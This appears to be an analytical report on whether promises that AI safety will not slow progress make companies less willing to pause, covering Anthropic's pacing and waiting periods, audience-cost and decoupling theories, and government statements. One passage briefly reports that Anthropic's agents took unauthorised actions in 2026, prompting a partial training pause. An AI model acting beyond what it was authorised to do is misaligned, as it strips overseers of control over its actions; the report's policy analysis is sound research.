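# Promises That AI Safety Will Not Slow Progress, and Their Effect on Willingness to Pause

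## What it means to promise safety without slowing down

A no-slowdown promise is a public assurance that a safety measure, or safety governance in general, will not slow AI development. Governments make such promises when they announce AI policy, and AI companies make them about their own precautions. Safety advocates also make them to win over people who fear that rules will make their country or company lose its lead. The worry is that someone who has said for years that safety takes no time will have trouble asking for time when a model turns out to be dangerous. The reply is that without the promise there might be no testing or rules, and so nobody able to notice the danger.

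Slowing, pacing and pausing AI development are different acts, and someone who rules out one of them may still favour another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This need not be a retreat, because he had already written in September that pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

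### How companies build frontier models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI companies build these models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many kinds of tasks.

Such a model is a computer program full of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the long computation that adjusts them. Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power. In this stage, the model learns patterns from a huge amount of data. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

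A company's staff can use a finished model before customers do, including to build the next model. Using AI to make better AI is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes it as a spectrum in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The spectrum runs from models writing code for filtering data, which they have done for years, to a model that would build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon.

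*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examines how much the company's AI development has sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

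A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company takes a protective step chosen in advance, which may be to stop. One example of a threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

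Thresholds can sound more precise than they are. Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the change. In its stock-market filing that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably already met it.

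### Delay, pause and pacing

A delay is any postponement, for safety reasons, of a model's training, internal use or release. A pause stops a defined activity until a set date or until some condition holds.

A pause can cover only a small part of a company's work. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, and later resumed most of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing infeasible, he means a pause in AI development as a whole.

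In 2026, AI companies adopted the word "pacing" for slowing capability progress without halting it. Axios calls it the "more anodyne" term. Others define it differently. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses it for any intervention that delays AI reaching a given level of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists a mandatory temporary pause as the first of its four options. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pausing, which means halting progress and resuming it later, possibly in a worse position, from pacing, which means choosing a speed and could include going faster when security is good. Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. A company can therefore endorse pacing without saying how much it will slow down, and listeners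 can imagine a delay of anything from a fortnight to a year.

### Training, internal use and release

Where a delay falls in a model's development matters as much as how long it lasts. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

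A delayed release is the kind of slowdown the public notices most, but it may not slow the growth of capabilities at all. Engineers inside the company can keep using the finished model to write code, run experiments and train its successor while customers use an older one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and argues that releasing a model slows development. Before a launch, a company has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks that AI research does not need, such as slide design. This work takes effort away from the next model, so a company that stopped releasing models could speed up. Patel wants a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. The argument that withholding models speeds a company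 up has a limit, because sales help pay for computing power, and a company that withheld its models for long enough would presumably have less to spend on training. Over a delay of a few weeks, that effect is probably small.

Lifland, who models the speed of AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that postponing pre-training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. He suspects that the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

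Delays to internal use directly target recursive self-improvement. A waiting period is a fixed time during which a new model may not help build its successors. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day one as an experiment. Anthropic's pledge, quoted in Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so by its wording staff may use the new model for other work from the first day. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) proposes a stricter rule that would bar every internal use except safety testing. Training could continue during the wait because, annawang reasons, developers would submit fewer versions of a model for testing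 if the rule stopped training as well.

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day period, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it stays modest because researchers can meanwhile use the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly less capable.

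Both sets of figures depend on the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI might accelerate, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland says his are very uncertain. Their ranking of the delays is more believable than the exact numbers. Waiting two weeks before using each new model internally probably slows capabilities progress more than a single six-week delay to pre-training, and delaying release may not slow it at all.

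### Three strengths of the promise

People who say that safety will not slow AI down may be making any of three claims:

1. This safety measure will not slow AI development.
2. Good safety policy need not slow AI development.
3. Safety governance must never slow AI development.

This report calls them the specific, the general and the absolute promise. They are easy to confuse in a speech, but two measures, a legal duty to publish a safety policy and a 90-day waiting period, show how much they differ.

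The specific promise is very likely true of the duty to publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. If a company already has the document, publishing it takes some lawyers' time and no training time. But the document may contain a commitment to stop, and a further law enforcing that commitment could cause a long delay, so the promise is safe only if it is limited to publishing.

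The specific promise is false when applied to the waiting period, because that measure is meant to cause delay.

The general promise is harder to test because "need not" has two readings. It can mean that some good safety policies cause no delay. The duty to publish is an example, and the waiting period doesn't contradict this reading. It can also mean that no good safety policy causes delay, in which case the waiting period must be bad policy, whatever danger it guards against. Anyone who accepts this broader reading has a reason to reject the waiting period before considering its merits.

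Some writers defend slowing down and still offer an assurance about speed by changing what they measure. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which accepts less speed now for more later. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may cause the United States to lose little or no speed overall, because its real edge over China is about nine times the computing power, not a few months of research. Amodei's September essay similarly claims that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Even if all of these claims are right, next year's models could still arrive late, because if every company slows by the same amount, each keeps its relative position but the technology comes later for everyone.

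The absolute promise is a rule about which measures to allow, not a forecast, so no finding about the effects of waiting periods could disprove it. It allows the duty to publish but rules out the waiting period, however alarming the new model, along with any other measure that works by taking time. A government that means the absolute promise literally would have to break it to require a delay. A government that made only the specific promise about publication can propose a waiting period the following year without contradicting itself.

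### Whether the promise changes what happens

A promise's effect matters as well as its consistency, because audiences do not parse promises this finely. Voters and shareholders may remember a narrow assurance about paperwork as a general one that safety requires no trade-offs. How the promise affects the chance of delay when there is good reason to think that going ahead on schedule would be unsafe is an empirical question. It could lower the chance by making a delay look like a broken promise. It could raise the chance by winning support for tests that reveal a danger and laws that let someone act on it. Or it could have no effect and simply be common where competition is fierce, with the competition determining who delays and for how long.

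Anthropic's waiting period is a reason to take that last possibility seriously. Amodei had spent the autumn calling for a slowdown and had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted one of 14. The Straits Times read the gap as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and from the race with rivals. The example is imperfect evidence because Amodei had also given his assurance about commercial advantage. Still, if a company whose leader openly asks for delay waits only 14 days, a short delay at another company is weak evidence that a no-slowdown promise caused it.

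Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but each is incomplete. Public statements show who made the promise and how strongly. Company safety frameworks show whether it was included in the written rules about stopping. The record of actual delays is the most direct evidence of behaviour, but only a few companies build frontier models and they all compete with one another, so it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of competition. A company that never delayed may also have had no reason to. Spaceflight, aviation, drug approval and industrial work offer a longer history of people choosing between schedule and safety, but under rules and pressures that differ from those in AI. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because they can vary what a speaker admits about how much safety work slows progress and hold everything else fixed. Surveys can show how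 much delay the public would accept. But the people who take part in experiments and surveys seldom have a training run to stop or a competitor close behind them.

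## How such a promise could make a pause harder, and how it could help

Since AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, some people who work on AI safety have feared that these policies are popular because they do not make anyone stop. A company that agrees to test its models and halt at a threshold gives up little today, and it may expect to keep arguing that it is not yet time to halt. If a test finds something alarming, people at the company will look for the smallest fix that lets them resume, and somebody will point out that a more reckless rival is catching up. Even a real shock may wear off within weeks. Many supporters of testing prefer it to a moratorium because companies and governments will agree to it, and they are betting that people who refuse to stop now will be far more willing to stop later.

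This fear is about pledges to stop later, and people who hear such a pledge at least know that a stop may come. A no-slowdown promise comes without that warning, so it could leave people even less prepared for a delay.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an early form of safety framework, which includes conditions for stopping. METR, which had consulted with several parties on such policies, thought that widespread adoption of good ones would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called the policies a first step. If that step reassures people, it could make further steps easier or harder.

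### The argument in four premises

The case against the promise has four premises:

1. Some people support a safety measure only because they expect it to cost little time.
2. At some point, safety will require a delay anyway.
3. When it does, the earlier promise will make the delay less likely or shorter.
4. That loss is greater than whatever the promise gained by winning support for the measure.

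Defenders of the promise need the first premise, that some people's support depends on the assurance, at least as much as critics do. Otherwise, advocates could drop the assurance and lose nothing. The premise is plausible, since companies have adopted voluntary frameworks much more readily than they have accepted calls for a moratorium. But a framework also takes little effort to write, so companies might have adopted one without any assurance about speed.

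The second premise is uncertain, but even a modest chance of needing a delay is enough for the argument to matter. A company whose framework includes conditions for stopping has already conceded that the need could arise. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that protections will always be ready in time, can reject the premise. The length of a stop also matters. Fixing a faulty filter may take two weeks, but if a test convinced people that current training methods were too unreliable to build on, the remedy could take years. Hardly anyone who supported testing on the understanding that it was quick would have had such a long delay in mind.

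The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The theories supporting it come from international relations, psychology, sociology and accident research, and were not written about AI. Each describes how a past statement or habit could change a later decision, but none shows that this happens in AI companies.

The fourth premise compares two quantities, so it can be false even if the third is true. A promise could make a pause less likely in each case and still lead to more pauses overall, if it produced enough testing.

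### Going back on a public statement

A reversal cost is what a speaker loses in money, standing or support by acting against an earlier public statement. The best-known theory of such costs, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. At every moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an "audience cost" at home, which grows as the public confrontation continues. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

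An AI company's chief executive also has audiences: investors, staff, customers and governments. An executive who has told all of them that safety takes no time may look incompetent or dishonest when announcing a three-month pause. If the analogy with Fearon's model holds, the damage to the executive's reputation should be greater each time the executive has repeated the assurance.

There are good reasons to doubt that the penalty for breaking such a promise is large. Political scientists disagree about how often these penalties, known as audience costs, affect real crises, partly because sensible leaders avoid statements that leave them no way out. The promise that good safety policy need not slow AI development is general enough that an executive can, without disowning it, say that this case is exceptional or that a better policy would have avoided the delay. Audiences may also excuse a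 change of course if they learn that a dangerous test result prompted it.

Audiences may care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. An investor who hates a three-month pause would hate it even if the company had never promised that safety would not slow progress. The promise adds only the extra anger at its being broken, which experiments on audience costs have tried to separate from anger at the action itself.

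A worked example with invented numbers shows when a reversal cost would change a decision. Suppose that a company's leaders pause only if

p × L > D + C

where p is the amount by which a pause cuts the probability of a disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, D is the cost of the delay and C is the reversal cost. Let L be 1,000 and D be 10. If the leaders have promised nothing, C is 0, and they pause when p is more than 10/1,000, or 1%. If they have made a no-slowdown promise and C is 15, they pause only when p is more than 25/1,000, or 2.5%.

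The promise affects the leaders' decision only when p is between those two thresholds. With or without the promise, they carry on if p is 0.5% and pause if it is 5%. So a reversal cost does harm when the evidence is moderately worrying rather than overwhelming, as the first signs of a new danger often are.

The example assumes that the leaders count the whole loss, although outsiders would suffer most of it. If they count only a tenth, L is 100, and the same promise raises the threshold from 10% to 25%. A given reversal cost therefore distorts a company's decision more when the company counts less of the harm as its own.

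### Sticking with one's own decision

People may stick with a decision even when nobody would blame them for changing it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing with a chosen course although the results keep getting worse. The classic experiment is Barry Staw's from 1976. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat it in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*.

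Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play the part of a financial officer at an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly. The usual explanation is self-justification, meaning that giving the failing division more money let them avoid admitting a mistake.

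If this theory applies to AI, an executive who had personally assured the public that safety takes no time would want to see an alarming test result as a minor fault. Unlike reversal cost, the theory predicts that a new chief executive who inherited the promise would find it easier to pause than the one who made it, even if the public remembered the promise equally well in both cases.

Staw's result has not held up well. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people online. Those who had made the first choice themselves put more into it, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but after good news as well as bad. Bad news made people commit less, the opposite of what Staw found. Even people who had chosen a failing division themselves gave it less than half of the $20 million, an average of $8.4 million, compared with $7.0 million from people who had inherited the choice.

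Another attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. But *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies that found strong evidence linking money and time already spent to greater escalation. It also notes that most of this research looks at a single decision, whereas managers usually face the same failing project repeatedly.

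Personal responsibility probably makes people somewhat slower to change course, but the replications give little reason to expect an executive to ignore clear evidence of danger. These experiments also studied investments, and no participant had promised the public anything, so applying the results to promises is a guess.

### Policies that do not reach the work

A company that has promised to be both safe and fast can avoid the embarrassment of breaking either promise by keeping a written safety policy but working as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practices, or between those practices and the policy's purpose.

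Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why the first kind of gap is so common. Organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work, and adopting them brings legitimacy and money. But following them strictly can be inefficient. In one of the paper's examples, federal safety inspectors may hold up an organisation's dealings with outsiders for intolerably long. So the organisation keeps the procedures to preserve its legitimacy, but lets staff work around them to protect its output.

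The gap lasts because people avoid looking at it closely. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations make their goals vague, define them by activities instead of results, and turn inspection into a ceremony. They write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". An AI company could similarly report how many safety tests it ran without saying what result would have stopped the model.

A no-slowdown promise could widen the gap fairly directly. Suppose leaders have said that safety will take no time, and a safety review starts to hold up a launch. The manager responsible can ask the leaders to break their promise, or can shorten the review, run it after the decision, or make its conclusion advisory. The last three options keep the promise but weaken the policy.

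Inspectors can find this sort of gap between policy and practice by comparing the rules with what people did. A company that follows its rules perfectly can still have a gap between means and ends, which Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue has become more common and more consequential than the first kind. An AI company might run every test in its framework on time and publish every result, while the tests fail to detect the ability that makes the model dangerous. A promise about speed could contribute to this gap too, by encouraging the company to choose tests that take two days over tests that take two months.

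Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complicated, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. So a company that frequently revises its safety framework may be learning, or it may keep adjusting procedures whose effect on safety nobody can measure.

Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, does not require bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. A safety team and a product team could create such a gap without anyone intending it, if each did its job as it understood it.

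### Talk in place of action

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, went further and argued that the gap can be useful to an organisation. Many organisations face conflicting demands and cannot meet them all. They can respond with talk, decisions and products, satisfying one group with what they say, another with what they formally decide and a third with what they make. Brunsson called this hypocrisy and considered it something to expect from such organisations.

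His main example is a city government whose voters wanted many large investments, although it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The following year's budget contained four other projects, including a new town hall. In less than a year, the politicians had shown support for many projects, but the city built only the town hall.

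An AI company's pledge to stop if a model proves dangerous could have the same effect as the school. The pledge satisfies people who want caution, so they press less hard for it now, and training continues. This is the most cynical form of the fear about testing and safety frameworks, that the pledge makes a pause less likely by taking its place.

The same theory also suggests that a no-slowdown promise could make a pause easier. Brunsson observed that socialist governments often seem to find it easier than conservative ones to carry out conservative policies, and vice versa. His example is the most extensive socialisation of Swedish industry, which a liberal government carried out in the late 1970s. Talking in favour of one policy can make it easier to carry out the opposite one, just as a government with a hawkish reputation can make peace. A no-slowdown promise pleases people who want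 speed, so an executive with a long record of enthusiasm for speed might be able to delay a training run without frightening investors.

Reversal costs and organised hypocrisy lead to opposite predictions about the same promise. If reversal costs dominate, the executives who promise speed most loudly should delay least. If talk compensates for action, they should delay at least as often as others, though perhaps more quietly. The second prediction is harder to test because a public record would miss some of those quiet delays.

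### The habit of stopping

A sacrifice judgement is a decision to give up production goals for safety before the danger is certain. The term comes from David Woods, who studies how organisations manage risk. His *How to design a safety organization* (2012), which draws on NASA's experience, explains why such decisions become rarer between accidents. People under pressure to deliver cut back first on work that serves long-term goals such as safety. Margins shrink gradually, and nobody sees the whole change because the information is scattered across teams. After a failure, safety staff feel bold enough to interrupt production, but as the memory fades, production again takes priority over safety.

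Woods calls it a paradox that "safety investments are most important when least affordable". People have the least time to check whether they are cutting corners at the busiest moment in a race, so that is when they most need to check.

A promise that safety never causes delay could speed up this decline, because it makes every stop look like a failure of planning. A company that has never halted a training run on ambiguous evidence may not know who can order a halt, what to tell customers or what would justify starting again. Woods writes mainly about fading willingness to stop, so the idea that organisations also lose the skill extends his argument. The extension seems reasonable, and it suggests that small pauses could be useful practice even when the danger turns out to be slight.

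Advocates of the promise can also find some support in Woods. He writes that safety staff face a dilemma of "cold water and an empty gun". They throw cold water on projects by raising questions that stop progress, but have little to offer when managers ask how to restore safety under real deadlines. Managers start to leave them out of decisions, and they lose touch with the work. His remedy is a safety group that is independent of management but involved in everyday decisions, with its own resources to help other teams. He thinks such a group can advance safety and production together. An assurance that safety staff will not delay work needlessly could help them get included in decisions, though a group that could never delay work would have lost the independence that Woods considers essential.

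### Good brakes and faster cars

People who say that safety and speed go together often compare safety measures to good brakes, which let a car go faster. This comparison describes risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel safer to take more risk. If better brakes halve the chance of a crash at any given speed, and the driver speeds up until the chance is back where it was, the driver arrives sooner but is no safer than before.

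Woods and Cook (1999), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, write that people in complex systems such as hospitals constantly adapt to the risks they perceive, and that their perceptions are only partly accurate. They also write that systems under pressure move towards the limits of what they can safely do. A frontier AI company with a better test for dangerous abilities might likewise train a more capable model sooner than it would have without the test.

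Drivers will vary in how much of the gain they use for speed. People who use the comparison may have in mind a driver who uses half of it and ends up both faster and safer. But by the saying's standard, a driver who uses all of it for speed, and is no safer, has also succeeded. A no-slowdown promise has the same weakness, since a company can keep it without becoming any safer.

The comparison also leaves out the driver. Brakes allow a higher speed only because the driver will use them, sometimes hard, and accept arriving late. The saying therefore supports a company that is able and willing to stop. A company that rules out any stop can't justify its speed by citing the saying, even if it has invested in the ability to stop.

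### How the promise could make a pause more likely

These mechanisms matter only if someone finds the danger. If a promise that safety will not slow progress persuades a company to test, or a legislature to require testing, the tests produce the evidence that a later pause would depend on. The promise may also lead to jobs for people who report dangers and a rule about who must be told.

Testing can also make a pause less disruptive. A company that knows which ability is dangerous can stop the relevant part of its training and continue the rest. This lowers D in the formula, so a smaller p is enough to justify stopping.

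Insincere talk can also bind people later. In 2013, the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that gaps between what companies say about social responsibility and what they do are not necessarily bad. They used the term "aspirational talk" for statements of ideals that a company does not yet meet, and thought such talk could prompt companies to improve. Employees and critics can quote the statements and ask the company to live up to them.

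Meyer and Rowan noticed something like this inside decoupled organisations. People who publicly display confidence also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent". An engineer who joined a company because of its safety policy may insist on following a clause that the company's lawyers thought was only for show.

But a no-slowdown promise contains two aspirations, to be safe and to be fast, and people will choose which one to hold the company to. Safety staff and regulators may insist on safety, while investors insist on speed. Aspirational talk is more likely to produce a pause if it includes a specific condition for stopping and someone outside the company can tell whether that condition has been met.

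Such a statement also creates a reversal cost for carrying on. Suppose the company in the first worked example has publicly pledged to stop at a certain threshold and would lose 15 by breaking that pledge. Once it crosses the threshold, this loss cancels the reversal cost of 15 from its promise about speed, so the company again pauses when p is more than 1%. Reassurance paired with an if-then commitment may therefore do much less harm than reassurance alone, provided that outsiders would notice if either promise were broken and would mind equally.

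Brunsson and the three communication scholars describe the same gap between words and deeds, so observing a gap cannot show which of them is right, but watching how it changes over time can. If talk works as an aspiration, practice should move towards the words. If it works as a substitute for action, we would expect the gap to stay open, or the company to weaken its words when the time comes to act on them.

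A second worked example, again with invented numbers, weighs the gain in detection against the loss in willingness to stop. Without the promise, suppose that few companies test thoroughly, and they detect a serious hazard only 20% of the time. Those that do detect it take it seriously, and a pause follows 90% of detections. The overall chance of a pause when a hazard exists is 20% × 90%, or 18%. With the promise, testing spreads and detection rises to 60%. What happens next depends on how far the promise has weakened people's willingness to stop:

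| Case | Hazard detected | Pause follows detection | Overall chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Promise, moderate harm to willingness | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Promise, break-even | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Promise, severe harm to willingness | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The promise can cut willingness to stop from 90% to just above 30% and still help overall, because detection has tripled. This margin depends on how much detection improves. If the promise raised detection only from 20% to 30%, the break-even point would be 60%, and even the moderate case would do harm.

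The table counts every pause equally, although a promise might shorten pauses as well as prevent them. If pauses last four weeks without the promise and two weeks with it, the average pause time per hazard in the moderate case is nearly three-quarters of a week without the promise and about half a week with it. But a detection can be useful even if no pause follows, because a company may add a filter or restrict who can use the model, and this counts in favour of the promise.

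The table also omits the alternative that critics of the promise would prefer, which is to campaign for testing while admitting that it may cause delays. Whether this works better than the promise depends largely on how much support the admission would lose. Suppose it loses some support, so detection reaches only 40%, but a pause follows 80% of detections because nobody feels deceived. The overall chance of a pause is then 32%, higher than in any case in the table. If the admission instead loses nearly all the support, detection stays close to 20% and the promise may be the better choice.

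### Other reasons for not pausing

A company may carry on after a warning for reasons unrelated to what its leaders promised. Most of these reasons fit into the formula from the first worked example. Competition and lost revenue raise D, the cost of delay. Fear of China can also raise D, and it can lower p, because a pause in the United States prevents fewer disasters if a Chinese developer builds the same system anyway. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is low already has a small p. The law also matters, because it may or may not penalize companies for carrying on, and competition law can make them wary of agreeing to pause together.

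If these pressures are strong enough, the promise hardly matters. Suppose competition raises D from 10 to 100 while L stays at 1,000. The threshold for pausing is then 10% without the promise and 11.5% with it. Few estimates of the chance of disaster are precise enough for that difference to change the decision.

The explanations predict different behaviour, which gives some hope of telling them apart:

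| Main reason for not pausing | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The no-slowdown promise | Leaders who made stronger promises delay less than others in a similar market position. A successor who did not make the promise may find it easier to delay. |
| Competition | Delays shrink when a rival is close, whatever leaders have said. Companies will accept joint delays that they would refuse to make alone. |
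| Fear of China | Leaders accept delays that bind Chinese developers too, or that leave the American lead intact, and resist others. |
| Revenue | Companies put off research more readily than products that customers are waiting to buy. |
| Law | Companies delay where a regulator can force them to, and delays become more common when the law changes. |
| Belief that risk is low | Leaders carry on even when delay would be cheap. They say the same in private as in public, and strong evidence of danger changes their minds. |

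The paper *Coordinated Pausing* discusses how frontier AI developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If a company that had previously refused to pause agreed to stop whenever its rivals did, competition would explain its earlier refusals better than anything it had said about speed. If it still refused when its rivals were ready to stop, explanations other than competition would become more likely.

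Companies usually have several reasons to keep delays short, and one of them, competition, can also lead them to promise speed. Simply comparing companies that promise speed with companies that do not could therefore make the promise look more harmful than it is. More persuasive evidence would be a company that behaved differently after making a promise while its rivals, its finances and the law stayed much the same, or a record of somebody arguing against a particular delay because the company had said there would be none.

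## Government and company statements that safety will not slow innovation

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government set out its plans for regulating AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption". But she also argued that people would not trust AI and would be nervous about using it unless the government dealt with the risks, so the right sort of regulation would speed up adoption.

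This is an optimistic form of the general promise that good safety policy need not slow AI development. The measures behind it were modest. The government issued five principles, including safety and accountability, for existing regulators to apply, and at first decided against new legislation. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, unless they managed without one.

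Donelan's promise was mostly about how soon hospitals, banks and households adopt AI, which can happen at a different speed from AI development. A rule that made an AI company wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would hardly affect a hospital choosing software to read scans. A British minister could have supported such a rule without contradicting the white paper, though newspapers might have reported it as a contradiction.

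### Two California bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that innovation and safety could go together.

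Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said the bill could therefore give the public false confidence while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom too was promising that good safety rules could spare innovation, but he did not think SB 1047 would.

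A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it gives nobody the power to block a release. He said California had shown that it could protect its communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive". His promise is specific to this law, and it is weak because an industry can thrive while moving a little more slowly.

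Newsom rejected a bill that could have stopped a model and accepted SB 53, which lacked that power. This may not be why he treated them differently, since SB 53 also dropped a requirement for outside audits, followed the report of an expert group he had set up, and had Anthropic's support. Still, anyone drafting a third bill would have learned that a bill without the power to stop a model was easier to pass.

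### Speed as the priority

By February 2025, the American government had stopped saying that safety and speed went together. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) also quotes his criticism of "hand-wringing about safety". Vance assumed that safety would take time, and he chose speed instead of promising both.

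He came close to the absolute promise that safety governance must never slow AI development, but he asked for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it, which leaves room for some rules. The White House's AI Action Plan that July objected to "onerous" regulation. Donelan had earlier objected to a "heavy-handed and rigid" approach, and President Trump's June 2026 order objected to "overly burdensome" rules.

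Adjectives such as "onerous" should reduce what a speaker loses by going back on an earlier promise, because an official who later wants a delay can say that the delay is not onerous. They also make it hard to hold anyone to the promise, because the speaker decides what counts as a burden.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so the proposal was not mainly a reprieve for frontier developers. It is at most an example of the general promise that safety will not slow innovation, because the Commission kept the rules and argued about when companies could reasonably follow them.

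### Two attempts to document the shift

Kraus traced the change through statements by the G7, a group of seven large democracies. He found that AI first came up in a 1982 address by the French president, François Mitterrand, and was hardly mentioned again until 2016. The statements of the next few years were mostly enthusiastic. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the G7 produced a code of conduct that asked companies to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Its June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety".

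Besides counting words, which is a crude measure, Kraus compared the statements' contents and looked for the same change elsewhere. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and NATO had accepted that fast adoption would involve some "acquisition and procedural risks". He also listed counterexamples, including new state laws in America. His examples convincingly show that governments talked less about risk in 2025 than in 2023. They are weaker evidence about promises that safety will not slow innovation, because a government that never mentions safety has made no such promise.

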